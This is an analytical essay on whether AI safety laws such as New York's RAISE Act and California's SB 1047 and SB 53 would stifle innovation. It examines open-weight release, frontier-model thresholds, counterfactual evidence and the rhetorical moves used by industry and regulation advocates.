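# The claim that safety rules will halt technological progress, and how to test it

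## What the argument says and what would count as evidence

The innovation-or-death argument is the claim that lawmakers must reject a safety rule because it would halt progress and so endanger lives, prosperity or national survival. Companies, investors and their lobbyists have used it against rules for many technologies, and often in recent years against rules for artificial intelligence. The argument can be right, because a badly designed rule can keep useful things from patients or customers who need them, and the harm to them goes unseen.

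A dispute in New York shows how the debate usually goes. On 12 June 2025 the State Senate passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act. The bill would require any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train the most powerful models to write and publish a safety plan, tell the state about safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes (2025), compared the bill to seat belts and airbags and promised safety standards "without stifling innovation".

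Industry groups replied that the same bill would end innovation in the state. The American Innovators Network warned on its campaign page, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, that the bill would "Stop AI innovation", crush small startups, drive businesses out and put hundreds of thousands of jobs at risk. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the network, according to Transformer's October 2025 report *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

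Part of this dispute is about what the bill contained, which anyone can check by reading it. The network told New Yorkers that the $100 million threshold would count all the research behind a company's models over the company's whole life, so every startup would eventually cross it. The bill's definition counted only the computing costs of the final training runs of frontier models, although it did add those costs up over the years.

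The rest is prediction, and nobody can test it yet. The Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The version the state will enforce is also milder than the bill the industry attacked. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with language close to California's SB 53, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The New York State Senate's replacement text of 2026 drops the ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk and cuts the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million. So even if New York's AI sector is flourishing in 2028, that would not prove the network wrong about the 2025 bill.

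### Lost cures, lost industry, lost race

The argument varies with what people supposedly stand to lose. In the lost-cures form, that loss is a discovery. The trade group NetChoice warned in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* of harm to the development of solutions to pressing problems. The American Innovators Network named healthcare, education and climate research as fields where early regulation could block uses before they begin.

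The lost-industry form of the argument is that the discovery still happens, but somewhere else. A group of investors opposed the RAISE Act on these grounds in a letter published by Empire Report as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*. They feared the act would hurt the state's ability to attract and keep AI companies. Two years earlier, more than 150 executives had similarly warned the European Union that tough AI rules would open a "critical productivity gap" with the United States, as Shin reported in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (2023).

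The lost-race form replaces the rival state with a rival country, nowadays nearly always China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how President Trump and his allies have presented regulation as a way for the US to lose a global arms race. In the June 2026 op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Xu makes a milder version of the argument, that if America restricts freely available models, the rest of the world will adopt Chinese ones.

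People treat these forms of the claim as one, but they need different evidence. A laboratory's move from New York to Texas is a loss to New York but may not be a loss to patients. A claim about a race also needs evidence of what the rival will do if the rule passes, which figures on American companies cannot provide.

The argument rests on a respectable economic idea, opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever people give up when they choose something else. Levine (2025) uses this idea to argue against state AI rules in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, drawing on existing research about regulation and innovation. But writers who favour free markets do not all agree about AI rules. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey reviews the frontier-AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted and calls mandatory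 transparency the right starting point.

### Weights, open release and frontier models

An AI model of the kind in dispute is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running it on huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly so that the outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and keep adjusting it.

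Open release means publishing a technology so that anyone can copy, run and change it. For an AI model, this means publishing the weights. People in the field often call this "open source", by analogy with software whose code is public, but Xu acknowledges that open source AI consists mostly of open-weight models. The data and methods used to produce the weights may stay private.

The alternative is to keep the weights on the company's own servers and let customers send requests to them. The company can then watch for misuse, cut off a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model altogether. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies people have downloaded. Taking down the download page or releasing a safer version leaves those copies unchanged. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

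Both camps accept these facts but draw opposite conclusions. The AI Alliance (2025), an association whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, wrote to New York's legislative leaders that the people who deploy an open model, not its developer, control its use. It argued that making developers responsible for misuse would therefore be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, likewise predicted that liability for what third parties do would significantly reduce the development and use of frontier models in New York. Supporters of limits reason that any check has to come before publication because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A check at that point looks much more like a halt than a duty to fix faults later does. This probably explains why the innovation-or-death argument is so common in disputes over open release,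 including the July 2026 dispute that Masnick (2026) covered in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Lawmakers cannot easily enforce a phrase like "most capable", so they use stand-ins. New York's replacement text sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later retraining by the developer. The AI Alliance objects that this is a poor guide to risk, because methods improve and smaller models already compete with the largest. The objection to the number is fair, but it supports a better threshold at least as well as it supports having no rule, since a fixed count will exclude some dangerous small models as well as cover some harmless large ones.

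Under a tiered rule, requirements increase with the risk of the product or activity, and most of the field stays lightly regulated or unregulated. Under the replacement RAISE text, for example, a developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has no obligations. A developer that exceeds that threshold must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. If it also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. Academic research at universities is exempt. Anyone who says that such a rule will stop AI innovation in general has to explain how requirements on the top tier would affect everyone else. The AI Alliance argues that startups build on large developers' open models and would lose them.

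### Five things that "stalled innovation" can mean

The claim most plainly means that there will be fewer new products. Where a regulator must approve products before sale, as with medicines, researchers can count approvals; for AI they could count model releases. Such counts give a trivial variant the same weight as a breakthrough, and they omit products that companies never submitted. A fall in approvals may also mean that the regulator rejected products that deserved rejection. Patents are a common substitute, since inventors usually file them well before anything goes on sale. But a patented invention may never become a product, and patents probably undercount AI inventions because software companies often prefer secrecy.

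A rule can delay products without reducing their number. Time to market measures this delay, either as the years from first application to first sale or as the gap between a product's launch in one country and its launch in another. But it can be measured only for products that reach the market. If a slow process leads companies to abandon their most difficult projects, the average time to market can fall while the damage grows.

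Established companies may keep releasing products while newcomers disappear, so new firms should be counted separately, using company registrations, first-time applicants for approval, and first rounds of venture funding. These counts are relevant to the American Innovators Network's complaint that smaller companies are least able to absorb paperwork. However, they also rise and fall with interest rates and fashion, and they don't show whether the missing firms would have made anything worth having.

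Safety rules may also push work abroad or to another state. The obvious measures are investment and jobs by location, but announced investment often exceeds what companies spend, and a drop in one place looks the same whether the work moved or ended. Investment can also dip before a rule has affected anyone, because investors believe a prediction of ruin. A laboratory that leaves New York but keeps its customers there would still have to comply with the state's law, because the Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. To escape the law, it would have to stop serving New York, as the AI Alliance predicted that providers of free models would do.

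A change of direction is the hardest effect to detect, because total patents, investment and launches could hold steady while developers keep their weights private, drop a risky line of research or move engineers into testing. Only a breakdown by type, such as the share of new models with published weights, would reveal the change, and it would not show whether the new direction is worse. Engineers at a carmaker who switch from raising top speed to improving brakes are still innovating, and the legislature may have wanted that switch.

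A prediction that safety rules will halt technological progress is hard to disprove if it doesn't specify a measure, the size of the change or a date, because some indicator is always falling. A claim that a rule did no harm is equally hard to disprove if the person making it can choose the indicator, because another is always rising. It is reasonable to ask either side to specify all three.

### What would have happened anyway

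Even a well-chosen measure needs a comparison. Suppose a country requires every electric heater above 2 kilowatts to pass a fire test, starting in January. Makers launched 40 large heaters in the year before the test and 30 in the year after, and their trade association says the test destroyed ten products. To check that claim, we would need to know how many large heaters they would have launched in the second year without the test. What would have happened without the rule is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so any claim about lost innovation depends on an estimate of it.

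Small heaters, which the test does not cover, can serve as a comparison. Launches of small heaters fell by a fifth over the same period, from 60 to 48, perhaps because a mild winter hurt sales of all heaters. If launches of large heaters had also fallen by a fifth, makers would have launched 32. They launched 30, so the estimated loss is two products, rather than the ten the association claimed. Economists call this a natural experiment, in which an event changes a rule for some products or firms but not for similar ones, so researchers can compare the two.

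The same method can also show that the rule's defenders are wrong. If launches of large heaters had risen from 40 to 44 after the test took effect, the minister might have cited the rise as proof that safety rules don't slow progress. But if launches of small heaters had meanwhile risen from 60 to 90, large ones growing at the same rate would have reached 60. The test would then have prevented 16 launches that year.

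The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. This can fail if makers redesign a heater to fall under 2 kilowatts. Customers can still buy it, but the comparison counts it twice, as a missing large heater and an extra small one, which makes the rule look more harmful than it was. Makers may also rush models out before the deadline, which raises the first year's count and lowers the second's. With numbers this small, a difference of two could be due to chance. The count also doesn't show whether the two missing heaters would have caught fire.

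AI has so far produced few good natural experiments. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the field is growing so fast that almost any measure will be higher after a rule than before it. The companies also tend to sell the same models everywhere. If one of them changes its practice to satisfy California, New York and Illinois, customers in Ohio probably get the changed product too, so Ohio can't serve as an unaffected comparison. Much of the usable evidence therefore has to come from medicines and nuclear power, which have had decades of rule changes.

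It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, which are to set out the argument step by step, read what the rule restricts, and find out who gains if the rule fails. The next step is to compare earlier predictions of ruin with what followed, and to study the record in medicines and nuclear power. The last step is to estimate what would be lost by limiting open release, and to weigh the losses from delay against the harm the rule would prevent.

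## Setting out the argument and finding where it changes the subject

The innovation-or-death argument often comes as a single sentence. *Innovation Can’t Win*, an article from the AI training company DeepLearning.AI written in the style of a horror story, warns that AI's benefits will be "strangled by red tape". A sentence like that is hard to check. It becomes easier when written out in steps. If C stands for whatever class of things the rule covers, the argument about open release goes like this:

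1. The rule limits the open release of class C, for example the weights of the most expensive models.
2. Technological progress depends on open release.
3. So the rule will halt progress.
4. Lawmakers should reject any rule that halts progress.
5. So they should reject this rule.

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. If a town's trade depends on its roads and the council bans lorries over 40 tonnes from one of them, we would not conclude that trade will stop unless most of the town's goods travelled along that road in lorries that heavy. The argument about open release needs a similar extra premise, that class C makes up most of what progress depends on.

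The estimated loss of progress depends heavily on this missing premise. Let *s* be the share of progress that depends on open release, *c* the share of that contribution that comes from class C, and *r* the share of C's contribution that the rule would remove. The loss is roughly *s* × *c* × *r*. Suppose *s* is 80%. If class C supplies 5% of what open release contributes and the rule removes half of it, the loss is 2% of progress. If class C supplies 90% and the rule removes nine-tenths of it, the loss is about 65%. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people can agree about the value of open release and still differ thirtyfold about how much progress a rule would remove.

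The share *c* must measure how much the covered models contribute, not how many there are. The AI Now Institute notes that California's SB 1047, a frontier-AI bill the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only a very narrow class of models. That counts in the bill's favour, but a few models could still matter a great deal if thousands of firms build on them, as the AI Alliance says startups do.

Step 2 is also open to dispute. A Press Herald news report credits many big tech breakthroughs to developers who let others use their work for free. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, replies that most major breakthroughs in generative AI came from proprietary companies, since small open projects cannot afford the computing power, data and staff. Atkinson bases this argument on resources and does not count breakthroughs by origin. Both sides could claim the transformer, the design behind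 today's language models, because Google, a proprietary company, invented it and then published it in 2017. Openness also has benefits that have little to do with discovery, such as competition, which the open-weights letter quoted by Techdirt (2026) stresses.

### Switch and bait in one op-ed

A writer can hide the missing premise in two moves. The first, the switch, replaces a narrow proposal with a sweeping one. The second, the bait, lists benefits that only the sweeping proposal would threaten. "Switch and bait" and "innovation or death" are plain descriptions and do not seem to be established terms.

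The two moves appear in a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) republished on its website. The op-ed is about a new AI Safety and Security Board at the US Department of Homeland Security. It begins by accurately describing the board's purpose, which is to "advise the department, the private sector and the public" on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. A board that only gives advice cannot stop anyone from publishing anything, so class C is empty.

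In the next sentence, the op-ed accepts that the department should protect critical infrastructure, but presents the board as an example of Big Tech "feeding an anti-open-source message" to security agencies. Three paragraphs later, it has changed the subject from the board to "AI regulation", whose true purpose, it says, is to suppress open-source innovation and deter startups. The sentence after that says that the more onerous the regulation, the harder it is for startups, academics and hobbyists to comply, but the board had issued no regulation.

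The op-ed changes the subject to the open internet after a passage about Microsoft's old attacks on Linux, a free operating system. "Because the open-source community pushed back, we have the open internet," it says, and it calls the open internet the main driver of growth and innovation in the American economy. The open internet is valuable, but an advisory board did not threaten it, and even a strict rule on AI weights would not affect Linux or web servers. The Microsoft case is also a poor precedent because it involved a company disparaging a rival's product and no safety rule.

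Near the end, the op-ed argues against trying to beat China by "enacting onerous regulations", which the board had no power to enact. The closing sentence makes a reasonable request that is about the real board, asking the government to "give little tech a seat at the table".

The op-ed could have made a better argument from its own facts. None of the board's 22 members represented startups, and the AI companies on it had all publicly supported stronger rules, so the board's advice might well have led to rules that burdened small firms. To show this, the op-ed needed to say which rules the members were likely to recommend and who would have to obey them. It does quote the leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the need for safeguards, but OpenAI's Sam Altman, for one, was talking about the world's most powerful systems.

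An argument can also change the subject by citing a number that covers too much. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* cites an estimate that open source is worth $8.8 trillion and a study that found some of it in up to 98% of codebases. Those figures describe all open-source software, including the code in power grids and baby monitors. The Abundance Institute's *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* values open-source machine-learning software alone at $30 billion in 2022, about 300 times less. The smaller figure is more relevant to a debate about model weights, although the two estimates may not measure the same thing and open models have probably become much more valuable since 2022.

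### How it differs from better-known fallacies

In an ordinary bait and switch, a shop advertises a cheap television, tells customers it has sold out, and steers them towards a more expensive one. In switch and bait, the speaker starts by substituting a different proposal for the original, and wants the audience to reject the substitute and the original with it. The switch alone is a straw man, an attack on a proposal nobody made, and the bait makes that proposal look more dangerous.

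A false dilemma presents two options as the only ones when others exist. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that the debate about AI openness is trapped in one, the premise that AI is either "open" or "closed". A developer can publish some components of a system and withhold others. Someone who accepts the premise is more likely to miss a change of subject, because any limit on openness then looks like a decision to close everything.

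Someone making a slippery-slope argument accepts that a proposal is narrow but predicts that it will lead to a sweeping one. Evidence can support this prediction, for example a clause that lets officials extend the rule. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Shouldn’t Go the Way of Europe on AI* cites such a clause in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission decide on its own that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Heritage warns that this power could extend to many open-source models. The warning may be mistaken, but readers can look up the clause it is based on.

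In a motte-and-bailey, a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one later. For example, a lobbyist might predict the end of AI innovation in a speech and then, under questioning, defend only the claim that paperwork takes time. The speaker changes their own claim, whereas in switch and bait they change their opponent's proposal. The blog post *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* suggests that such changes would be harder to get away with if people had to write their arguments out visually, a remedy that also works against switch and bait.

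### Hirschman and the tobacco companies

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman found three recurring claims in two centuries of opposition to civil rights, universal suffrage and the welfare state. The perversity claim is that a reform will worsen the problem it is supposed to solve. The futility claim is that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy claim is that it will endanger something valuable that society already has.

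The innovation-or-death argument is mainly a jeopardy claim, but perversity and futility claims also come up in debates about AI. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute makes a perversity claim in an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode, where he says that government pre-approval of AI would create "a false sense of security". Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, came close to a futility claim when he said at a London conference that laws are often out of date by the time they pass, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*.

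Sorting claims this way can reveal conflicts between them. Some opponents of limits on open release say that Chinese developers will keep publishing powerful models whatever America does. Others say that the limits will cost the world new cures. But if Chinese developers keep publishing powerful open models, medical researchers can keep using them, and any cures that depend on open models are still possible. American companies might lose business, but that is a different objection from the loss of cures.

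Labelling an argument does not refute it, since some reforms do backfire. Hirschman also gave a chapter to the stock claims of progressives, including the comforting belief that reforms always support one another.

The "policy dystopia model" is a more recent scheme, based only on the tobacco industry. In *The Policy Dystopia Model*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016) analysed 65 papers from two earlier reviews of how tobacco companies had fought taxes and limits on marketing. Ulucanlar labelled every argument and tactic in the papers, and the team built its categories from those labels, an approach called grounded theory. The three met every four to six weeks to settle disagreements.

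They found that the companies' arguments combined into one story, in which the policy would fail and would also damage the economy and society. The companies exaggerated costs and played down or denied benefits. Predictions of more smuggling appeared in 14 of the papers, "nanny state" or slippery-slope arguments in 11, and complaints that the government was unreasonable or unaccountable in 21. The companies also arranged for others to make these arguments. In a 1989 document, Philip Morris planned to speak sometimes as itself, sometimes as "independent scientists" and finally as "the smoker". If the companies could not defeat a measure, they tried to delay or weaken it.

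The model helps to predict which arguments an industry will use, but not which of them are false, because a truthful warning about a bad law would also describe high costs and small benefits. The team began by rejecting the assumption that corporate lobbying is honest. The tobacco record justifies that starting point, but other industries' records may not. *Industry responses to unhealthy food retail promotion restrictions* later applied the model to food companies in Scotland, and *Looking back and planning ahead* applied it to the repeal of tobacco measures in New Zealand. Both studies used the model's own categories to sort their material, so a match is only weak evidence that the model applies widely. Tobacco also differs from AI and medicines because rules on those could delay something that would save lives. Cigarettes do not cure disease, which may be why lost innovation is not among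 the arguments in the tobacco study.

### The argument at its strongest

Anyone making the argument honestly has to state the missing premise and defend it. The simplest defence is that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's budget. An audit that costs $500,000 would take a quarter of a startup's $2 million budget but only 0.025% of a $2 billion budget. If each state writes its own rules, the cost multiplies. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) opposes a ban on state AI laws and describes this "patchwork" objection as the intellectual case for the ban.

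Banking shows that the burden can be real. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries should not drop safety rules to win an AI race, but concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking law after the 2008 crisis, raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year. Congress was targeting risk-taking on Wall Street, yet 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

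Exempting small firms answers much of this objection. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules that cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A startup would then avoid the audit, but not the loss of open models that the AI Alliance fears.

Legal uncertainty can do harm even when a rule is narrow. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models themselves. Members regarded requirements such as SB 1047's "kill switch" as incompatible with open distribution. They are right about any law that requires a developer to be able to shut down every copy of a model, including downloaded ones. A bill's text determines whether it contains that requirement. But if the wording is unclear, cautious lawyers may advise against publishing, and the law will then prevent releases the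 legislature meant to allow.

Rules can also widen without being amended. Suppose a law covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the price of computing halves every two years. If a training run of that size costs $100 million today, it would cost $12.5 million in six years, and much smaller companies would come under the law. Legislators can guard against this with a revenue test or a regular review of the threshold. Some rules become narrower, as New York's RAISE Act did, so a prediction that a rule will widen needs evidence about that rule.

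People who warn that companies will relocate often point to Europe. Younger said that Europe had no global-scale tech companies and that its tougher stance on the sector was partly to blame. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes most of the gap to fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Abiri also cites a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, in which 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But these founders may not move, and Tech Nation's own explanation focused on shortages of talent and growth capital.

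For some proposals the missing premise is close to true. Atkinson wants open models to meet the same standards on copyright, privacy and contracts as proprietary ones, with an exemption for non-profit scientific research. Exempt institutions would have to restrict access to verified researchers, so the exempt models would no longer be open to everyone. Developers who used only licensed or public-domain data would not need the exemption. But Atkinson admits that if the argument holds, open-source development could become "prohibitively expensive and complex". A critic who says that this proposal would stop much of the open release of generative AI is not changing the subject.

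### Whether slowing is as bad as stopping

Some writers believe that even a slowdown would be disastrous. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them is a form of murder. He objects to caution in general, so his argument gives no class C to examine. He also counts the lives that faster AI might save but leaves out the deaths it might cause.

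Thierer (2020), in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, makes a more careful case. He argues that people learn to live with new technologies, and improve them, through constant trial and error, and that restrictions imposed in advance would prevent this. But he also describes even slowing technological change as "a call for stasis, and stasis will be our ruin as a species". This sentence makes its own switch, from slowing to stopping, although technology that changes more slowly is still changing.

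Thierer accepts some limits, but says that people who propose them must show that the harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life and limb. Read literally, this test requires only one of these conditions, so a law against AI disasters that kill hundreds of people could meet it. If he means that a catastrophe must also be highly probable, the test would rule out most precautions against rare disasters. The case for trial and error is also weaker for the open release of AI models than for most innovations, because nobody can recall published weights.

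The R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* argues that the printing press led to more witch trials and two centuries of religious conflict but was still worth having. The example is a good reason to be patient with a technology's early harms. It is less relevant to a rule that would leave most AI alone, because the comparison is between having printing and not having it.

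A better reason to fear a slowdown is that discoveries build on one another. Suppose useful knowledge grows by 10% a year. A rule that delays everything by one year and then has no further effect keeps knowledge about 9% below where it would have been. A rule that cuts growth from 10% to 9% does less damage in the first year, but after 30 years knowledge is 24% lower and the gap is still widening. Anyone who relies on this argument should say which kind of effect they expect. A backlog when a licensing office first opens is a one-off delay. A review before every release could cause a one-off delay or slower growth, depending on whether developers can start on the next model while they wait.

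### Russell's reply and the opposite mistake

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the whole argument. He told a US Senate hearing that "there is no tradeoff between safety and innovation", because an AI system that harms people is not good AI (Russell, 2023, *AI Regulation*). According to Stellar Moments' summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he said in January 2026 that AI companies claim they should not have to meet any requirement on risk because they do not know how. He replied that this would not be acceptable for nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or airplanes.

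Russell's statement to the Senate is true only by definition. A rule can fail by holding back a safe system as well as by letting a dangerous one through. A patient who waits an extra year for a safe drug is worse off, even if everyone agrees that unsafe drugs are bad medicine. Harmless projects also have to spend time on compliance. The blog post *We can prevent progress* includes one researcher's estimate that requirements related to ethics review added "maybe more than half" of a project's effort.

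The comparison with medicines and airplanes is more persuasive. It shows that regulators do not normally excuse a company from proving safety because the proof is difficult. It does not show that the rules for medicines or nuclear power have done more good than harm, which their critics dispute. The comparison also creates a difficulty for Russell. The Stellar Moments summary says that nobody can yet calculate the risks of large language models, because nobody understands how they work, and that Russell doubts whether current methods of building them can ever support the guarantees he wants. If a law required such guarantees before release, class C would include every large language model. Russell could still defend that law, but he would have to admit the loss and argue that the danger justifies it.

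Some supporters of regulation make the opposite mistake, concluding that a particular rule will not reduce innovation because regulated industries still innovate. Common Dreams' *AI and Autocracy*, for example, states that "targeted regulation does not slow innovation". Continued innovation in regulated industries disproves the claim that rules always halt it, but does not show how much more those industries would have innovated without the rules, or whether the proposed rule resembles the existing ones.

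Abiri gives a much fuller defence of regulation, but the evidence has similar gaps. Abiri argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief holds only if a lead in AI lasts, oversight seriously slows development, and racing ahead makes a country safer. Abiri challenges the first condition by reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that dropped its rules might therefore gain only a few months, though Abiri accepts that even a temporary lead could justify the sacrifice if it were decisive.

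The evidence that oversight does not slow development is weaker. Abiri says that environmental standards did not kill the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD", the American and Chinese makers of electric cars. But the success of two companies does not show what carmakers would have produced without the standards. Funding rose by 15% for British financial startups that joined a regulator's "sandbox", where firms test products under supervision. But a sandbox helps firms enter a market that is already regulated, so this is evidence for helpful regulators, not for stricter rules. IBM reported that shared data standards cut the time it spent clearing outside data by 58%, but this was the company's own programme, not a legal requirement.

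To show that China also regulates AI, Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months. Yet the article calls the supposed trade-off between innovation and regulation "largely illusory". Abiri also concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. This is easier to defend, but anyone who relies on it still has to show that the rule under discussion is well designed.

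## Checking what the rule restricts

Reading the rule is the quickest check on a claim that it will end open release, or innovation generally, but it has to be the right version. Legislators often amend a bill after its critics have spoken, so a complaint that was true of the March draft may be false of the August one. Six questions cover most of what matters:

1. Who does the rule cover?
2. What brings them under it (computing power, spending, revenue or a type of use)?
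3. What must they do?
4. What does the rule forbid?
5. If someone else alters the product, who is liable for the altered copy?
6. What is the penalty, and who can impose it?

The answers are usually in the definitions, where a word or two can change how much a rule covers. A rule that applies only to models passing both a computing test and a price test covers far fewer models than one that applies to models passing either. A duty to shut down models "controlled by" a developer covers only those on the developer's own machines, but without those two words it might extend to every copy in the world. After writing down the six answers, the reader can compare each one with what opponents said.

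### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In a statement on the possible veto, the AI Alliance repeated its concerns from May that the bill would "chill innovation" by burdening open-source developers, leave startups with fewer advanced models to build on, and make everyone more dependent on proprietary ones.

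The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Someone who retrained a covered model took on a developer's full duties only if the retraining took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, the best-known large open model of that summer, which put it well below the 10²⁶ threshold. A startup that built on it would have had no duties under the Act. In the previous section's formula, *c*, the share of open release's contribution that came from covered models, was close to zero when the bill passed. It would probably have grown, since a successor trained with three times as much computing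 would have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human supervision, as well as "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

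The bill prohibited releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Only the state attorney general could sue over a breach of the safety duties. For a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10% of the computing cost of training the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost was $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

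The final text does not support opponents' best-known complaint, which was about the shutdown duty, the "kill switch" that members of r/LocalLLaMA regarded as incompatible with open distribution. It defined a full shutdown as stopping training and shutting down the models and derivatives the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights did not have to be able to switch off other people's copies. But a separate clause required large computing centres to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, which could have affected someone running an open model at that scale.

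The bill's text gives more support to the complaint about altered copies. Developers had to describe how their tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing a model's safeguards. Suppose a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but $20,000 of retraining removes the refusal. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can decline to offer that retraining, while a company that publishes them cannot prevent it. So it might have been lawful to sell access to a model but unlawful to publish its weights. The bill did not ban open release, but its main prohibition would have applied more strictly to open models than to closed ones, and the difference would have grown as models became more capable. The AI Alliance was therefore right that the bill could cause a loss. Supporters could reply that the stricter treatment was the bill's purpose, since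 published weights are harder to protect from misuse, so the dispute is about whether the danger justifies the loss.

The bill was also unclear about who was responsible for cheap alterations. Its definition of a derivative included a copy of a model that someone had retrained with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out copies whose retraining cost less than $10 million, which is nearly all of them. The drafters probably meant to include them. A court might have corrected the error or applied the literal wording, so a cautious lawyer would have had to plan for both.

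### What the amendments changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows five rounds of amendment between 5 June and 22 August 2024 alone, and these addressed several objections. The bill as introduced set no minimum training cost and covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Training methods improve quickly, so within a few years much smaller companies would have had models that met that standard. The final text dropped the standard and added the $100 million minimum.

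The early definition of a shutdown included all copies and derivatives of a model, and did not clearly limit the developer's duty to those it held. The early text also set no point at which responsibility passed from the original developer to someone who retrained the model. Open-source developers had good reason to object to both. The later addition of the words "controlled by a developer" and a $10 million retraining threshold resolved most of their objection.

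Earlier drafts of SB 1047 required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The final text required reasonable care, a standard courts routinely apply, and removed the perjury clause. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analysed the March version, described a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. The final text changed this entity to a nine-member board, including one seat for the open-source community, that approved regulations such as updates to the thresholds.

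The amendments did not resolve two of the objections. Developers still had to judge an "unreasonable risk" in advance, and they still had to consider what strangers might do to a published model. The AI Alliance did not specify in its statement which clauses it objected to, so a reader cannot tell whether it meant these two requirements or clauses that the legislature had already changed.

Newsom gave a different reason for the veto. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of how people used them, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings and put too many rules on large models in harmless ones. The concern about small models is a reason for a wider law, so the veto does not show that he accepted the claims about open source.

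### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It has the same thresholds and two tiers as New York's replacement text. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model, and the largest must also publish a risk plan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state and federal proposals, lists SB 53's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents as 15 days and its maximum fine as $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no shutdown duty and doesn't ban the release of risky models, so a developer can publish weights after completing the paperwork.

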